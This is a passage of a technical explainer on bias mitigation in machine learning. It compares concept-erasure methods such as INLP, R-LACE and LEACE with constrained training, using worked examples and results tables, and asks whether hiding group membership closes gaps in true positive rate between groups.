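4. Refit the final layer on the projected vectors to predict the task label.

Each round removes one dimension. Under standard training conditions, each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection.

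Suppose an encoder gives each of the 3,000 people in the running example one of four vectors. The first classifier finds w = (0.8, 0.6):

| People | Number | Vector | Group score | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 800 | (1, 7) | 5 | (−3, 4) |
| Group A, negative | 1,200 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| Group B, positive | 200 | (−3, 4) | 0 | (−3, 4) |
| Group B, negative | 800 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

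In the first row, the group score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, and subtracting 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) from (1, 7) gives (−3, 4). After the projection, both groups occupy the same two points, and a linear classifier can still separate positives from negatives.

Some group information remains, because group A makes up 80% of the people at (−3, 4) and only 60% of those at (0, 0). But group A is the majority at both points, so no classifier can predict group more accurately than guessing A for everyone, which meets INLP's definition of removing the information. Another round would remove the direction of the line through the two points and put all 3,000 people at (0, 0), which would destroy the task information as well.

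Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed that gender can be undetectable in the vectors across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses, for instance. So in their fairness experiments, they trained each round's group classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen task class. In the example, this version would have nothing left to remove after the first round. It also suits equal opportunity better, because that criterion compares groups among actual positives.

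INLP hides the group only from linear classifiers. In a test on word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before INLP and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85%. The cleaned vectors should therefore go only to a linear final layer. Ravfogel and colleagues add that hiding the group differs from equalising TPRs, although the two tended to occur together in their tests.

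### Extending the projection to many groups

Subramanian and colleagues extended INLP to several attributes and their intersections. In each round, they train a linear classifier for each group and stack the weights as the rows of a matrix. They then project the representations onto the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces, which contains only vectors that score zero on every classifier.

The drawback is that each classifier can remove a separate dimension. With the 80 subgroups in the hate speech data, a round can remove up to 80 dimensions, so four rounds could remove every dimension of a 300-dimensional vector. In the test, the classifier's performance dropped sharply after four rounds.

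Their repair removes only the principal component of the classifiers' weights in each round, roughly the direction the weights have most in common. Suppose two classifiers find the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Removing both would leave nothing of a two-dimensional vector. The direction midway between them, about (0.95, 0.32), accounts for 90% of their combined squared length, and removing it leaves one dimension. Each round now does less damage but also removes less group information, so the engineer can choose more finely where to stop. On the hate speech data, this gave a better trade-off between performance and fairness than removing all the directions at once.

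### R-LACE: finding the smallest subspace to remove

INLP often removes more than necessary. R-LACE, introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2022, treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a linear classifier that predicts the group as well as possible, and the other chooses which k dimensions to remove to make that prediction as poor as possible. The second choice is awkward to optimise because a projection either removes a direction or keeps it. R-LACE therefore allows partial removal during training, which makes the set of choices convex, and alternates gradient steps between the two players.

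They compared the methods on vectors from BERT, a language model released in 2018. Here is how often linear classifiers then identified the gender and profession of the people in the biographies:

| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |
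| Always guessing the most common answer | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing a single dimension, whereas INLP needed to remove about 100. But it shares INLP's main weakness of not hiding gender from non-linear classifiers, which still identified it from word vectors with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

INLP is inefficient because it removes the direction that best predicts the group, which usually isn't the direction between the groups' averages. In the example, the average vector is (2.8, 4.6) for group A and (−0.6, 0.8) for group B. The difference, (3.4, 3.8), points in a different direction from w. Projecting out this difference would equalise the averages in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this method on word vectors. The method hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of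 INLP and disturbed the similarities between words less.

### LEACE: an exact solution

*LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant prediction if and only if the groups' average vectors differ. With a convex loss, which includes the usual training losses, replacing a group's scores with their average never increases the average loss. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, this replacement gives every group the same score, so a constant prediction is at least as good as any linear classifier. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant prediction.

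Many linear edits equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. It has a closed form, so it needs no gradient training:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average vector. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with group membership, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

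For two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × (ẑ(x) − p) / R²

where δ is group A's average minus group B's, and p is group A's share of the population. A linear regression predicts membership of group A from the vector, with ẑ(x) as its prediction and R² as the share of the variation it explains. LEACE thus estimates each person's group from their vector and shifts the vector to cancel the difference in averages. It needs group labels for fitting, but not when the classifier is in use.

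In the example, the regression is perfect, so R² = 1. With p = 2/3, LEACE moves every vector in group A by −δ/3 and every vector in group B by +2δ/3. The results lie on a line parallel to the one through (0, 0) and (−3, 4), so one number gives each person's position:

| | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 5 | 4.67 |
| Group B, positive | 5 | 5.67 |
| Group A, negative | 0 | −0.33 |
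| Group B, negative | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average of group A | 2 | 1.67 |
| Average of group B | 1 | 1.67 |

LEACE hides the group from linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, though it is often said to hide it from every linear classifier. After LEACE, the best classifier trained this way gives everyone the same 67% chance of being in group A. A hand-picked linear rule that assigns negative positions to group A and positive ones to group B would be right for 2,200 of the 3,000 people, or 73%. A non-linear classifier could identify everyone's group from the four positions.

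LEACE also handles many groups while removing few dimensions, at most C − 1 for C non-overlapping groups (*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, 2026). The 80 hate speech subgroups come from 16 full intersections, and the average vector of any broader subgroup is a weighted average of theirs. Equalising the 16 averages therefore equalises all 80 and removes at most 15 dimensions. The averages of small intersections are still hard to estimate. *KINDER* (2026) proposes a projection method for intersectional and unevenly represented groups that uses a prototype for each group in a non-linear space.

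### Equal averages overall or within each class

LEACE equalised the groups' overall averages in the example but introduced a difference within each class. Group A's positives are now one unit below group B's positives, and its negatives are one unit below group B's negatives. This offset equals the difference in the groups' shares of positives (0.4 − 0.2) times the distance between positives and negatives (5).

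He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If two groups have different shares of positives, no useful linear score can have equal group averages both overall and within each class. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each class and lets the overall averages differ. In the example, it would move both groups' positives to one point and both groups' negatives to another. One round of INLP does the same, but with different points.

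They tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE reduced how often a linear classifier ranked a random positive above a random negative from 0.907 to 0.731, where 0.5 is chance, while TC-LEACE reduced it only to 0.865. A chest tube is not a demographic attribute, and its association with a collapsed lung is unusually strong. On photographs of faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the difference between the methods was small.

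In the same face data, after LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the method and between 0.54 and 0.55 on new images, so the linear guarantee held approximately on new data. Small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90, which shows that most of the information was still there.

### Attempts at non-linear removal

Hiding the group from non-linear classifiers is much harder. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can do this in general without damaging the vectors, because they could in principle contain group information in encrypted form.

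Several recent methods still aim for it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce new vectors and a decoder to reconstruct the originals from these and the group label. Their loss is the reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty weight λ times a measure of how strongly the new vectors depend on the group. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the group is fully hidden and everything else is preserved.

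That guarantee assumes that the information to be kept is independent of the group. The running example breaks this assumption, because 40% of group A and 20% of group B are positive. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, but small departures from it did little harm in a simulation. *MANCE* (2026) similarly notes that profession and gender are often entangled in a model's vectors, so removing one damages the other. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found, however, that removal preserved more useful information in more capable language models, whose vectors separate concepts better.

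### Editing language models

A language model has many layers, and each produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). *LEACE* introduced a way to remove group information from the vectors at every layer. The method fits an edit to the first layer, passes the edited vectors on, and fits the next edit to what the second layer then receives. Fitting all the edits separately on the original model could leave some group information behind, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

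Engineers rarely refit the final layer of a large language model, so an edit's side effects matter more. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE, which adds a second requirement to LEACE, that the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label stay the same. They proved that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if the engineer refits a linear final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The extra requirement therefore helps only when the final layer stays frozen or the refit uses regularisation.

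One experiment applied LEACE and SPLICE to frozen Llama models and tested them on unfinished sentences about people in various professions. For Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in how stereotypically male a profession is originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. This factor fell to 0.88 with LEACE and 0.82 with SPLICE, where 1 means no effect. The models should still use factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The corresponding factor for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE, but only to 13.4 with SPLICE.

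Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the internal representations of models that screen job applicants. They considered LEACE a poor fit because it needs a group label for each vector, and such labels rarely exist for individual tokens. Instead, they averaged each layer's vectors over texts about each group and used the difference between the averages as the group direction. While the model ran, they moved every vector's component in that direction to the midpoint between the groups. Setting the component to zero had left some models unable to give valid answers.

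When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. After the edit, the difference was typically under one point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. This is the best evidence that the approach works in modern language models. The directions came from separate synthetic data but still worked on real résumés. However, the data didn't record which applicants were qualified, so the test could measure differences in acceptance rates but not in TPRs.

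### Setting the strength

The methods differ in what the engineer can adjust:

| Method | What sets the strength | Use of task labels |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Number of rounds | None, or to pick one class per round |
| INLP for many groups | Number of rounds and directions removed per round | None |
| R-LACE | Number of dimensions removed | None |
| LEACE | Nothing to set | None |
| TC-LEACE | Nothing to set | To equalise averages within each class |
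| SPLICE | Nothing to set | To preserve the covariance with the task |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | Rank of the projection | None |
| Simai and colleagues | Weight λ | None |

The recommended setting for R-LACE is the smallest number of dimensions whose removal fully hides the group from linear classifiers. INLP has no such natural setting, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of the number of rounds somewhat arbitrary. They used 300 rounds for BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. In a test on tweets with a strong link between race and sentiment, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the TPR gap with little loss of accuracy. After that, both the gap and accuracy fell faster. *Shielded Representations* (2023) explains that each projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds reduce them to zero.

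None of these settings corresponds to a tolerance, and even SPLICE preserves a covariance rather than the final classifier's accuracy. An engineer who needs every group's TPR to be within five points of the overall rate has to clean the vectors, refit the final layer, measure the gaps and try again if any are too large. With INLP, the engineer can change the number of rounds before trying again, but LEACE has no setting to adjust, so the engineer has to use another method.

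## Does hiding group membership equalise performance?

Representation debiasing assumes that a classifier cannot treat groups differently if it cannot tell them apart. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero, the X-ray model with larger performance gaps than radiologists, also picked up far more about patients' race and other characteristics than radiologists did. Finding both in one model makes the assumption plausible, but does not show that the information about patients' groups causes the gaps.

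Leakage is how well a separate classifier, the attacker, can recover group membership from a model's internal vectors. If hiding group membership equalises performance, reducing leakage to chance level should also close the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) between groups.

### A proof for balanced data

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, offered a proof of this for balanced data, where the two groups are the same size and half of each group is positive. An attacker who guesses at random is then right 50% of the time. Their argument runs as follows:

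1. If no attacker can beat 50%, the vectors have the same distribution in both groups.
2. The classifier sees only the vectors, so it predicts a positive equally often in both groups. This is demographic parity.
3. Half of each group is positive, so a group's rate of positive predictions is half the sum of its TPR and its false positive rate (FPR). Therefore TPR_A + FPR_A = TPR_B + FPR_B.
4. Therefore TPR_A = TPR_B, which is equal opportunity.

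The last step is a mistake, because two sums can be equal when their parts differ. Suppose each group has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the encoder turns each person into a single number, 0 or 1:

| | Positives at 1 | Positives at 0 | Negatives at 1 | Negatives at 0 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

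Each group has 100 people with the number 1 and 100 with the number 0, so even the best attacker guesses a person's group correctly only half the time. The most accurate classifier predicts a positive for everyone with a 1, which gives TPRs of 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B. The 20-point gap remains because the number predicts the label less well in group B, and hiding group membership doesn't change that.

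The proof works if we also assume that the classifier is equally accurate in both groups, but that is close to what the proof was supposed to establish. With balanced labels, equal accuracy means that TPR − FPR is the same in both groups. TPR + FPR is also the same, so the TPRs must be equal.

### Leakage within each class

A better test is whether an attacker can recover the group among actual positives only. In the example, an attacker who guesses A when the prediction is 1 and B when it is 0 is correct for 90 + 30 = 120 of the 200 positives, or 60%.

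This kind of leakage does limit the TPR gap. Take equal numbers of positives from each group, and let the attacker guess A whenever the classifier predicts a positive. If group A has the higher TPR, the attacker is right with probability

½ × TPR_A + ½ × (1 − TPR_B) = ½ × (1 + TPR gap)

The best attacker does at least this well, so if its accuracy is q, the TPR gap is at most 2q − 1. At q = 60% the limit is 20 points, equal to the gap in the example, and at q = 50% the gap must be zero. More generally, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) state in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that demographic parity follows if the vectors have the same distribution in every group overall, while equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity, follows if they have the same distribution across groups within each class.

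The limit applies to the best possible attacker, while experiments use the attackers that researchers managed to train. Ravfogel and colleagues found with the biographies that an adversary's failure during training is weak evidence that group membership is hidden. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a tweet classifier against an adversary, the adversary's accuracy at predicting the author's race ended at 49.0%, but a new attacker with the same design reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on new tweets. When the classifier was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%.

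### Groups with different shares of positives

In the running example, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are positive. If the vectors have the same distribution in both groups, the classifier must predict positives at the same rate in both. Suppose it also had the same TPR, t, and the same FPR, f, in both groups. Then

0.4t + 0.6f = 0.2t + 0.8f

which is true only if t = f. Such a classifier flags healthy people as often as sick ones, so it is useless. Any useful classifier must have unequal TPRs, unequal FPRs or both. Equal TPRs are still possible, but group B pays for them in false alarms. With a TPR of 0.90 in both groups and an FPR of 0.10 in group A, the FPR in group B has to be 0.30.

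Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information. For the tabular data, they therefore used fair normalising flows, which does remove it, by mapping the groups' data onto a common distribution. The table shows three of the datasets. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

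| Dataset | What the method equalises | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Vectors overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | Vectors within each class | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | Nothing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Vectors overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | Vectors within each class | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
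| | Vectors overall | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| | Vectors within each class | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Equalising the vectors overall nearly achieved demographic parity on all three datasets, but it made the equalised odds gap worse on all three. Equalising them within each class did much better on Adult and slightly better on Dutch, but it failed on Communities & Crime, where attackers could still recover some group information within classes. In medicine, if one group's patients tend to be more severely ill, the method has to give the same vector to patients with different severities. It can also reach equality by lowering performance for the better-off group instead of raising it for the worse-off one.

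Recommender systems provide more evidence that hiding the group promotes demographic parity. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) trained models on the film ratings of about 6,000 people. They measured how well a classifier could predict a user's gender or age from the model's vectors or from its 40 recommendations. Methods that reduced leakage from the vectors made the recommendations more alike across groups. But once the AUROC for the vectors had fallen to about 0.6, the classifier could infer almost nothing about gender or age from the recommendations, so reducing leakage further would have brought no benefit. Two methods with the same leakage could also differ substantially in how much the classifier could infer from their recommendations. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that leakage is a poor way to compare methods,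 even when the goal is similar recommendations rather than equal accuracy.

### Eight methods compared

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of the link between leakage and TPR gaps. The researchers compared eight ways of training a classifier on the two tasks they had also used to test their loss penalty. The first task was to predict the sentiment of tweets by writers of African American and Standard American English, and the second was to predict the occupations of men and women from their biographies. A frozen pretrained model (DeepMoji for the tweets, BERT for the biographies) turned each text into a vector, and the researchers trained a small network on these vectors.

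They measured leakage by training a neural network to predict the group from the small network's last hidden layer. The TPR gap is again the root mean square over classes. The figures are averages over five runs, in percentages for leakage and percentage points for the gap:

| Method | Use of group membership | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: TPR gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
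| Ordinary training | None | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Nullspace projection (INLP) | Hides it | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Adversaries | Hides it | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Contrastive, overall | Hides it | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within classes | Hides it | 80.1 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 14.8 |
| FairBatch | Resamples the data | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| Loss penalty | Reweights the data | 85.7 | 9.9 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
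| Gate | Feeds it to the classifier | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |

The contrastive methods train the network to keep the classes apart while mixing the groups together. The overall version came closest to hiding the group. On the tweets, its leakage was four points above chance, but its TPR gap was 11.9 points, larger than the gaps of four methods with far more leakage. On the biographies, it had the lowest leakage and the largest TPR gap.

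Gate adds the person's group to the classifier's input, so an attacker can always recover it. Its gap was within half a point of the smallest on both tasks, and its accuracy was the highest. Hiding the group is therefore not necessary for a small gap. Including the group can even help, since the same words may predict different things in different dialects. But Gate also trains on rebalanced data, so the group input may not fully explain these results.

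Shen and colleagues found correlations between low leakage and small gaps of 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies, and concluded that the two are unrelated. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 samples for each family of methods, which does not increase the number of methods compared. With eight independent methods, a correlation of 0.07 would have a margin of error of about 0.7 in either direction. Gate and the overall contrastive method are more convincing evidence, because one clear exception is enough to refute the rule that low leakage and small gaps go together.

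The leakage measure is also a poor test of INLP, because the attacker was a neural network and INLP hides the group only from linear classifiers. INLP may have greatly reduced the group information that a linear final layer could use, which would explain why the gap on the tweets fell from 38.8 to 14.4 points.

### Why hiding the group sometimes works

The design of the tweet experiment favours hiding the group. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English, but in the test data both figures were 50%. Ordinary training therefore taught the classifier to use dialect as a shortcut to sentiment, and the shortcut failed in the test. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such demographic shortcuts as a key concern in medical AI too.

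Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that if the training and test data come from the same distribution, removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless. Removal is effective if it takes out information an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the label. The proof assumes that an ordinary model encodes group information only when this improves its predictions. Removing information the model would have encoded therefore lowers accuracy, and removing any other group information has no effect because the model would not have encoded it.

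The assumption is doubtful for real networks, which often encode things they do not need. The result also covers only accuracy, so removing group information might still narrow the gap while causing more errors. But the prediction about accuracy held in 660 training runs on medical images. When the training and test data matched, accuracy in both groups stayed about the same or fell after group information was removed.

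Jones and colleagues then damaged one group's training data in three ways and tested on undamaged data. When they blurred half of the group's positive images, removing group information improved accuracy for that group, provided the group was easy to recognise from the images. It helped little when they deleted half of the group's positive images or mislabelled them as negative. When the group was hard to recognise, removing group information substantially reduced accuracy for everyone, probably because that information was mixed up with signs of disease. Before removing group information, an engineer should therefore have a specific reason to think that the model relies on a shortcut that will fail in use.

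### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Leakage shows that group information is present in the vectors, not that the classifier uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the two separately on 230,697 X-rays. For six pretrained models, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify each of 24 patient characteristics. They then removed the linear trace of that characteristic, retrained the disease classifiers and recorded the drop in AUROC:

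| Characteristic | AUROC for identifying it | Drop in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to identify, but the disease classifiers hardly used it. Heart failure mattered far more because it is closely associated with several of the findings the classifiers were looking for. Disease AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow that gap. The gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. Kim and colleagues measured AUROC, not TPR, and removed mainly linear information, but their results are still strong evidence that readable group information need not be the cause of a gap.

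Training for fairness can even increase leakage of group membership. Lohaus and Kleindessner (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that the more strongly they trained a deep network towards demographic parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from it. The network had learned to recognise group membership and used it to compensate for differences between groups.

### No representation is fair for every population

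Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no representation fixed in advance can guarantee demographic parity for every population, unless it gives everyone the same vector. This limit applies to representation debiasing, whose supporters hope to debias the vectors once and then use them for many tasks.

The proof starts with a representation that distinguishes at least some people, so a classifier can use it to accept some and reject others. Such a classifier must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If an accepted person and a rejected person belong to different groups, they are such a pair. If they belong to the same group, anyone from the other group can be paired with whichever of the two had the opposite outcome. In a population made up half of people like the first member of the pair and half of people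 like the second, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

The proof uses an extreme population, but milder changes in population are common. A bank's applicants differ between branches and from year to year, so a representation that gives equal acceptance rates at one branch may not do so at another.

Equalised odds raises a further problem even when the population stays the same. Suppose a hospital wants one representation that allows perfect detection of both pneumonia and fractures, and that guarantees equalised odds for any classifier built on it. The guarantee must then hold even when the fracture detector is judged as a pneumonia detector, and vice versa. Lechner and colleagues prove that this is possible only if each condition is equally common in the two groups.

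These results rule out a universal guarantee, but hiding group membership can still work in a particular case. A designer who knows the population can guarantee demographic parity for it. The proof about changing populations disproves the claim that vectors can be made safe for any later use. It also applies to any classifier that does not treat everyone alike, including one from constrained training, so it is not a reason to prefer constraints. Equalising the vectors within each class is somewhat more robust. Parikh and colleagues show that this equality survives a change in how common a disease is in each group, as long as the model still represents the sick and healthy people in each group as it did before.

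### Stereotyped associations are a separate problem

Some debiasing methods target a language model's associations, such as a link between "she" and "nurse". In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that how a model represents words about a group need not be related to how well it works for members of that group.

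In a hypothetical country, southerners use "northern" as a term of complaint, and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier learns that "northern" is negative. Removing this association would not help northerners, since the word never appears in their texts, but it would make the classifier worse for southerners by causing it to miss some of their complaints.

Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 language models from the BERT era. They measured each model's association between gender and occupation in three ways, and checked how well its guesses for missing words matched those of men and women. They found no consistent relationship between the strength of the association and the gender gap in performance. RoBERTa-base, for instance, was among the most biased models on one association measure but had the smallest gender gap on one of the two performance measures. Thirteen models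 are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the researchers reported only the sign of each correlation, not its size.

### Other uses, and a decisive experiment

Defenders of these methods can reply that hiding group membership has other purposes, such as privacy. A company that shares its vectors with outsiders may not want those outsiders to work out a user's race or age. Leakage is the right measure for that purpose, although a method that stops only linear attackers gives little protection. Cabello and colleagues suggest that reducing association bias is worthwhile for preventing stereotyped text and poor inferences, whether or not it narrows performance gaps.

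Defenders of hiding group membership can also cite *Drop the shortcuts*, a study of medical images, which reports that image augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) improved fairness and made race harder to detect. But augmentation changes many other things about a model, so making race harder to detect may not be what improved fairness.

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary leakage while keeping everything else the same. They could take one trained encoder, remove group information in small steps and refit the same final layer each time. At each step, they would use the strongest attackers available to measure leakage among actual positives, and they would measure every group's TPR with its margin of error. As a control, they would remove the same number of random directions, since any loss of information can shrink a gap by making the classifier worse for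 everyone. They would also need two kinds of test data, one with the same distribution as the training data and one in which a known shortcut fails.

With no leakage among positives, the TPR gap must mathematically be zero. The experiment would show whether the gap shrinks steadily as leakage falls, and whether the classifier is still useful at zero leakage.

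## Which method keeps more accuracy for the same gap?

A hospital that must reduce its gap in true positive rate (TPR) to five percentage points will want the method that loses the least accuracy. In the direct comparisons on text, from 2021 and 2022, constrained training did better than nullspace projection (INLP). The same comparisons show that simpler methods, such as rebalancing the training data, can do about as well as constrained training.

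### Constraints against projection

Subramanian and colleagues compared the two methods on two tasks. In the first, they trained a small recurrent network to detect hate speech, using 23,000 tweets labeled with each author's gender, age, location and race. These attributes define the 80 subgroups mentioned earlier. In the second, they trained a classifier built on BERT to distinguish nurses from surgeons, using 13,000 short biographies labeled with each person's gender and whether they lived in a wealthy country. The classifier could easily learn gender stereotypes from this data, because 90% of the surgeons were men and 87% of the nurses were women.

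Both methods have settings that trade performance for fairness, so the researchers tried many settings of each. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of positive predictions that are correct. On validation data, they kept the models that gave up at most 5% of performance and chose the one with the smallest average violation. They then repeated the choice with a limit of 10%. These are the test results for hate speech:

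| Method | Groups | F1 (5% limit) | Average violation | Maximum violation | F1 (10% limit) | Average violation | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Projection | One attribute at a time | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| Projection | Full intersections | 0.785 | 0.083 | 0.312 | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
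| Projection | Every subgroup | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.453 | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| Constraints | One attribute at a time | 0.777 | 0.048 | 0.230 | 0.724 | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| Constraints | Full intersections | 0.772 | 0.063 | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
| Constraints | Every subgroup | 0.759 | 0.059 | 0.135 | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.150 |

With the 10% limit, constraints on the full intersections beat all three versions of projection on all three measures. With the 5% limit, constraints on single attributes had almost the same F1 as projection on every subgroup, but their average violation was little more than half as large.

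The difference was larger for nurses and surgeons:

| Method | Groups | F1 (5% limit) | Average violation | Maximum violation | F1 (10% limit) | Average violation | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.955 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.955 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| Projection | One attribute at a time | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.291 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.291 |
| Projection | Full intersections | 0.956 | 0.090 | 0.313 | 0.956 | 0.090 | 0.313 |
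| Projection | Every subgroup | 0.917 | 0.090 | 0.242 | 0.904 | 0.088 | 0.224 |
| Constraints | One attribute at a time | 0.953 | 0.041 | 0.134 | 0.940 | 0.028 | 0.102 |
| Constraints | Full intersections | 0.949 | 0.065 | 0.225 | 0.908 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Constraints | Every subgroup | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.170 | 0.905 | 0.035 | 0.137 |

Constraints on single attributes cut the average violation by more than half and lowered F1 by only 0.002. Projection barely reduced the violation, and for two of its three versions, raising the limit from 5% to 10% made no difference. Gender is closely tied to occupation in this task, so removing gender also removes much of what separates nurses from surgeons. A constraint acts directly on the TPRs and lets the network keep that information.

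Using intersectional groups helped only in some cases. On hate speech with the 10% limit, projection on every subgroup had a lower average violation than projection on single attributes (0.054 against 0.076). With the 5% limit, constraining every subgroup reduced the maximum violation on hate speech from 0.230 to 0.135, but the average violation rose slightly. The paper's text says these constraints also had the lowest average violation, but in its table the single-attribute version has the lowest. On the biographies, constraints on single attributes were at least as good as the intersectional versions on every measure.

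The maximum violation can depend on a handful of people, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs, so small differences between versions mean little. The advantage of constraints over projection is more convincing because it appears on both tasks and at both limits.

### Adding penalties and rebalanced data

Shen and colleagues tested more rivals in the paper that introduced their loss penalty. The tasks were the same as in their leakage study, with 100,000 tweets and 257,000 biographies for training, and the encoders were again frozen. The table gives averages over ten runs, with accuracy in percent and the TPR gap in percentage points:

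| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: TPR gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| Projection (INLP) | 72.8 | 36.8 | 79.5 | 13.5 |
| Adversaries | 74.5 | 30.6 | 79.7 | 16.8 |
| Constraints | 75.2 | 15.9 | Did not converge | – |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 10.8 |
| Downsampling | 76.2 | 15.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 |
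| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 8.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| Fixed penalty, only raising weights | 75.9 | 13.8 | 80.0 | 9.0 |

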